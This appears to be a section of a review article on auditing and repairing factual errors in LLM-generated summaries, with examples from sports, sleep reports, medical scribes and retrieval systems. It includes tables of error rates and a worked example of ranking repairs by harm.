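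The experiment produced 180 summaries, in which the researchers marked 3,312 errors by hand. The table gives the average number of errors per 100 words:

| Input | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table rows | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 2.17 | 2.14 |

Supplying the evidence as JSON instead of the original text cut the error rate by 69% for Llama and 65% for Qwen. When Llama described one overtime period from the original text, it wrote that a player had tied the game "at 130–129", when the score was 123–123. Its description of the same period from JSON had no errors.

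The two models had different error profiles. These rates combine all three formats:

| Errors per 100 words | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 1.82 | 0.93 |
| Wrong description of a play, such as "layup" for a jump shot | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Names | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Opinions, such as "pivotal moment" | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Misleading context, such as a player who was not in the game | 0.10 | 0.19 |
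| Claims the annotators could not check | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Llama used about 8 to 12 numbers per quarter, compared with Qwen's 5 or 6. Combined with the average lengths of the summaries, these figures suggest that roughly one number in five was wrong for both models. Counting wrong numbers per 100 words would therefore make Llama seem much worse than Qwen and exaggerate the difference in how well they handle numbers.

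Changing the input format reduced each of the first five error types in the table, and each effect was statistically significant. Someone who treated these types as separate problems might have built a number checker, a name checker and so on without trying this change.

The format may not account for all of the improvement. The original text abbreviated players' first names, as in "L. James", while the other versions gave them in full, so the abbreviations probably caused some of the wrong names. JSON also made the input five to six times as long, at 70,000 to 80,000 tokens, and the summaries still averaged about ten errors each.

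One researcher marked all the summaries, and a second person independently marked nine of them. They agreed on 96% of the number errors but only 57% of the wrongly described plays and 31% of the opinions, so the rates for number errors are the most reliable. Both models date from 2024. Current models would probably make fewer errors and might benefit less from JSON.

### Moving calculations into ordinary code

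Another repair is to take a task away from the language model. Cheng, Han and Sun (2026) did this for short sleep reports in *Think Fast, Talk Smart*. In their design, ordinary code compares the night's measurements with the user's averages, chooses which measurement to report and decides which possible causes the user's records support. A language model then puts the results into words.

They tested six models on 280 nights of data from 20 people. When the code controlled the analysis, 0.7% of the numbers were wrong on average. When a model did everything in one step, its error rate was between 11.0% and 54.2%, or between 3.4% and 38.9% with worked examples and more detailed instructions. In one typical error, a model reported that a user had slept 1 hour 38 minutes less than average, when the difference was 1 hour 9 minutes.

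The researchers then gave individual steps back to the models. The table shows averages across the six models:

| What the model did besides writing | Wrong numbers | Wrong measurement chosen | Unsupported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Compared the measurements | 16.9% | 41.3% | 7.3% |
| Chose what to report | 1.2% | 65.8% | 8.7% |
| Decided which causes to mention | 1.5% | 2.5% | 24.5% |
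| Prepared the facts for the writing step | 4.8% | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| Everything, without examples | 24.5% | 80.2% | 11.2% |
| Everything, with examples | 23.8% | 68.6% | 2.0% |

Poor comparisons also led to poor choices of what to report, so a wrong choice can come from either step. The models made errors even when they only had to organise facts the code had already worked out.

The examples and extra instructions greatly reduced the number of unsupported causes, but they raised the rate of wrong numbers in four of the six models.

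Cheng and colleagues work for Eight Sleep, a sleep-technology company, and scored the reports against their own system's facts and rules. A "wrong" choice of measurement therefore means that the model departed from the company's rule, which may not have misled the user. The result for numbers is more general because subtraction has a right answer. Still, this approach suits tasks with structured data and stable rules better than open-ended summaries.

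### Repairs that add errors

Leung and colleagues used their error profile to improve their own system. They divided documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model, which reduced the number of wrong answers from 832 to 534. The errors did not fall evenly:

| Type of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passage separated from its context | 207 | 78 |
| Relevant passage not retrieved | 229 | 122 |
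| Misinterpretation | 178 | 164 |
| Fabricated content | 34 | 53 |
| Wrong dates or order of events | 3 | 13 |
| Wrong numbers | 16 | 19 |

Generation's share of the errors rose from 33% to 54%, mostly because other errors fell; the number of generation errors rose only from 272 to 288. The increase in fabricated content may be real, perhaps because the extra passages confused the model. It may also come from the labels, which were often wrong and gave each answer only one error type. An answer with both a retrieval error and a fabricated detail could have been labeled a retrieval error before the retrieval was repaired and a fabrication afterward.

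A plausible repair can also make a system much worse. Asgari and colleagues tried having a model list the facts from a medical consultation before writing the note. Compared with an earlier prompt that skipped this step, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 across 25 notes, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. Correcting text after it is written carries a similar risk. The cardiology pipeline introduced errors into claims that had been right. Each repair therefore needs a new audit that covers every error type and includes a sample of outputs that were correct before the change.

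### Weighting errors by harm

A count treats a misspelt name and a wrong dose as equal. Weighting errors by harm avoids this, but the ranking then depends on the weights. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors rated the possible harm from errors in 356 draft notes on a scale from 0 to 5. The study uses "hallucination" for false information that nobody had discussed during the visit. The same ratings give different rankings:

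| Measure | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Notes affected | 64 | 41 |
| Sum of the severity ratings | 129 | 109 |
| Sum of the squared ratings | 343 | 345 |
| Notes with a rating of 4 or 5 | 7 | 9 |

Omissions come first if an error rated 5 is five times as bad as one rated 1. If it is 25 times as bad, omissions and hallucinations are about equal. Hallucinations come first if only serious errors matter, although a difference of two notes could easily be due to chance.

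Severe errors have a different profile in Anderson, Mohan and colleagues' *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (2025), which tested five AI scribes on 14 simulated consultations. Omissions made up 76% of all errors and were involved in nine of the 13 most dangerous. The only error the researchers considered potentially fatal was closer to a distorted paraphrase than to an omission. The doctor planned to immediately admit a patient with sepsis and start antibiotics, but the note described admission as something to consider and made the antibiotics conditional on confirming an infection.

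Systems with similar error rates can also differ in how serious their errors are. Wang (2026) found this when comparing 21 open-weight models in *ERRORQUAKE*. Fabrications were much more prominent among severe errors than mild ones.

People should set the harm weights, or at least check them. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of the same examples. In one condition, people's average ratings for colour errors and age errors differed by about 20 points, while GPT-4o's differed by two.

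### A ranking of three repairs

The expected benefit of a repair depends on how common an error is, how much harm it does and how many such errors the repair removes. Let r be the number of errors per 1,000 claims, h the average harm of each error and s the share that the repair removes. If the repair also adds a errors per 1,000 claims, with an average harm of g, its net benefit is

B = r × h × s − a × g

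Suppose that a system makes three types of error and that the available repairs add no new ones. All the figures here are invented:

| Type | Errors per 1,000 claims | Harm per error | Total harm | Share removable | Harm removed | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | **40** | 1 | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong number | 20 | 3 | 60 | 60% | **36** | 24 |
| Distorted paraphrase | 15 | 5 | **75** | 20% | 15 | **60** |

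Unsupported claims are the most common errors, and distorted paraphrases do the most harm, but repairing wrong numbers brings the largest benefit. If the repairs cost about the same, a product team should start with the numbers. Researchers might choose distorted paraphrases instead, because the existing repair removes few of them and they would still cause the most harm after all three repairs.

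Small changes can reverse the order. If the average harm of an unsupported claim were 2 instead of 1, repairing those claims would remove 40 units of harm and come first. If the number repair introduced five distorted paraphrases per 1,000 claims, it would add 25 units of harm, and its net benefit would fall from 36 to 11, the lowest of the three. A team should therefore try several plausible values before relying on such a ranking.

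### Matching repairs to error types

A provenance check, which traces each number to its source, suits misattributed numbers. The checker for research papers left many traceable numbers uncertified, so such a check can reduce human checking but not replace it. Arithmetic errors call for a calculator or ordinary code, as in the sleep reports.

Date normalisation converts every date to a standard form before the model compares or orders them. It should help with relative dates and durations, because code can reliably count days once it has the right dates. It can't help if the system attaches a date to the wrong event. For errors of time and number, Leung and colleagues recommend structured prompts, reasoning along a timeline and code, but they did not test these repairs. The benefit of date normalisation for generated summaries is still uncertain.

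Prompting a system to preserve the certainty of its sources only partly prevents distorted paraphrases. A verifier can compare the certainty of each claim with that of the passage it restates and flag changes for an editor. The editor has to confirm each flag, because judges of certainty are less reliable on single sentences than on averages over many. Comparing certainty would also miss changes of scope, such as dropping the word "mild".

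If the evidence is missing, the system should say so instead of guessing. Asgari and colleagues' results offer uncertain support for this. A revised prompt that let the model enter "unknown" for a missing status reduced major hallucinations from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. But the revision also changed the template and style instructions, and the older prompt already told the model to write "not mentioned" where information was absent. The "unknown" option may therefore have contributed little to the improvement.

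Forced abstention can do more harm than good. In Pavlíček and colleagues' small collections, the automatic rules changed 24 verdicts to "not enough information". This removed ten correct verdicts and corrected five wrong ones, while the other nine remained wrong. The most harmful rule required extra evidence for claims about what someone had said. It was wrongly applied to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb. Another rule let the system report a conflict only when there was evidence on both sides. It corrected three verdicts and did no harm.

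Strictly requiring a system to use only retrieved evidence has a similar drawback. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) found that in 30% of cases, this requirement made performance worse than using no retrieval.

### Profiles from other systems

An error profile from another system can suggest what to look for but is a poor basis for choosing a repair. Leung and colleagues ran their system on two sets of documents. Chunking caused more than a quarter of the errors in one set. It caused none in the other, where people had already divided the documents into self-contained paragraphs, so better chunking would have been wasted effort there.

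Some patterns hold across subjects. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* found that models ignored relevant evidence in 28.4% of medical cases and 42.3% of Wikipedia-based cases, while the evidence itself failed in only 7.0% and 5.8%. In Leung and colleagues' original system, however, two thirds of the errors arose before generation, so the weakest stage depends on the system as well as the subject.

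Products for the same task can also differ widely. The free scribe that Anderson and colleagues tested omitted or misreported 46% of the key facts, compared with 17% to 23% for the four commercial ones. All five scribes got the same fact right only 36% of the time, so one scribe's errors are a weak guide to another's.

The effect of a repair may not transfer between models either. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same evidence and applied an earlier set of abstention rules to their verdicts. With the rules, one model gained four correct verdicts and another lost 15, mainly because the second model often marked a claim as supported but also reported that the evidence covered too little of it.

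Researchers seldom test whether their results hold in other settings. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies. Only two tested their systems on data from other institutions or populations, and only one analysed the harm that errors might do to patients.
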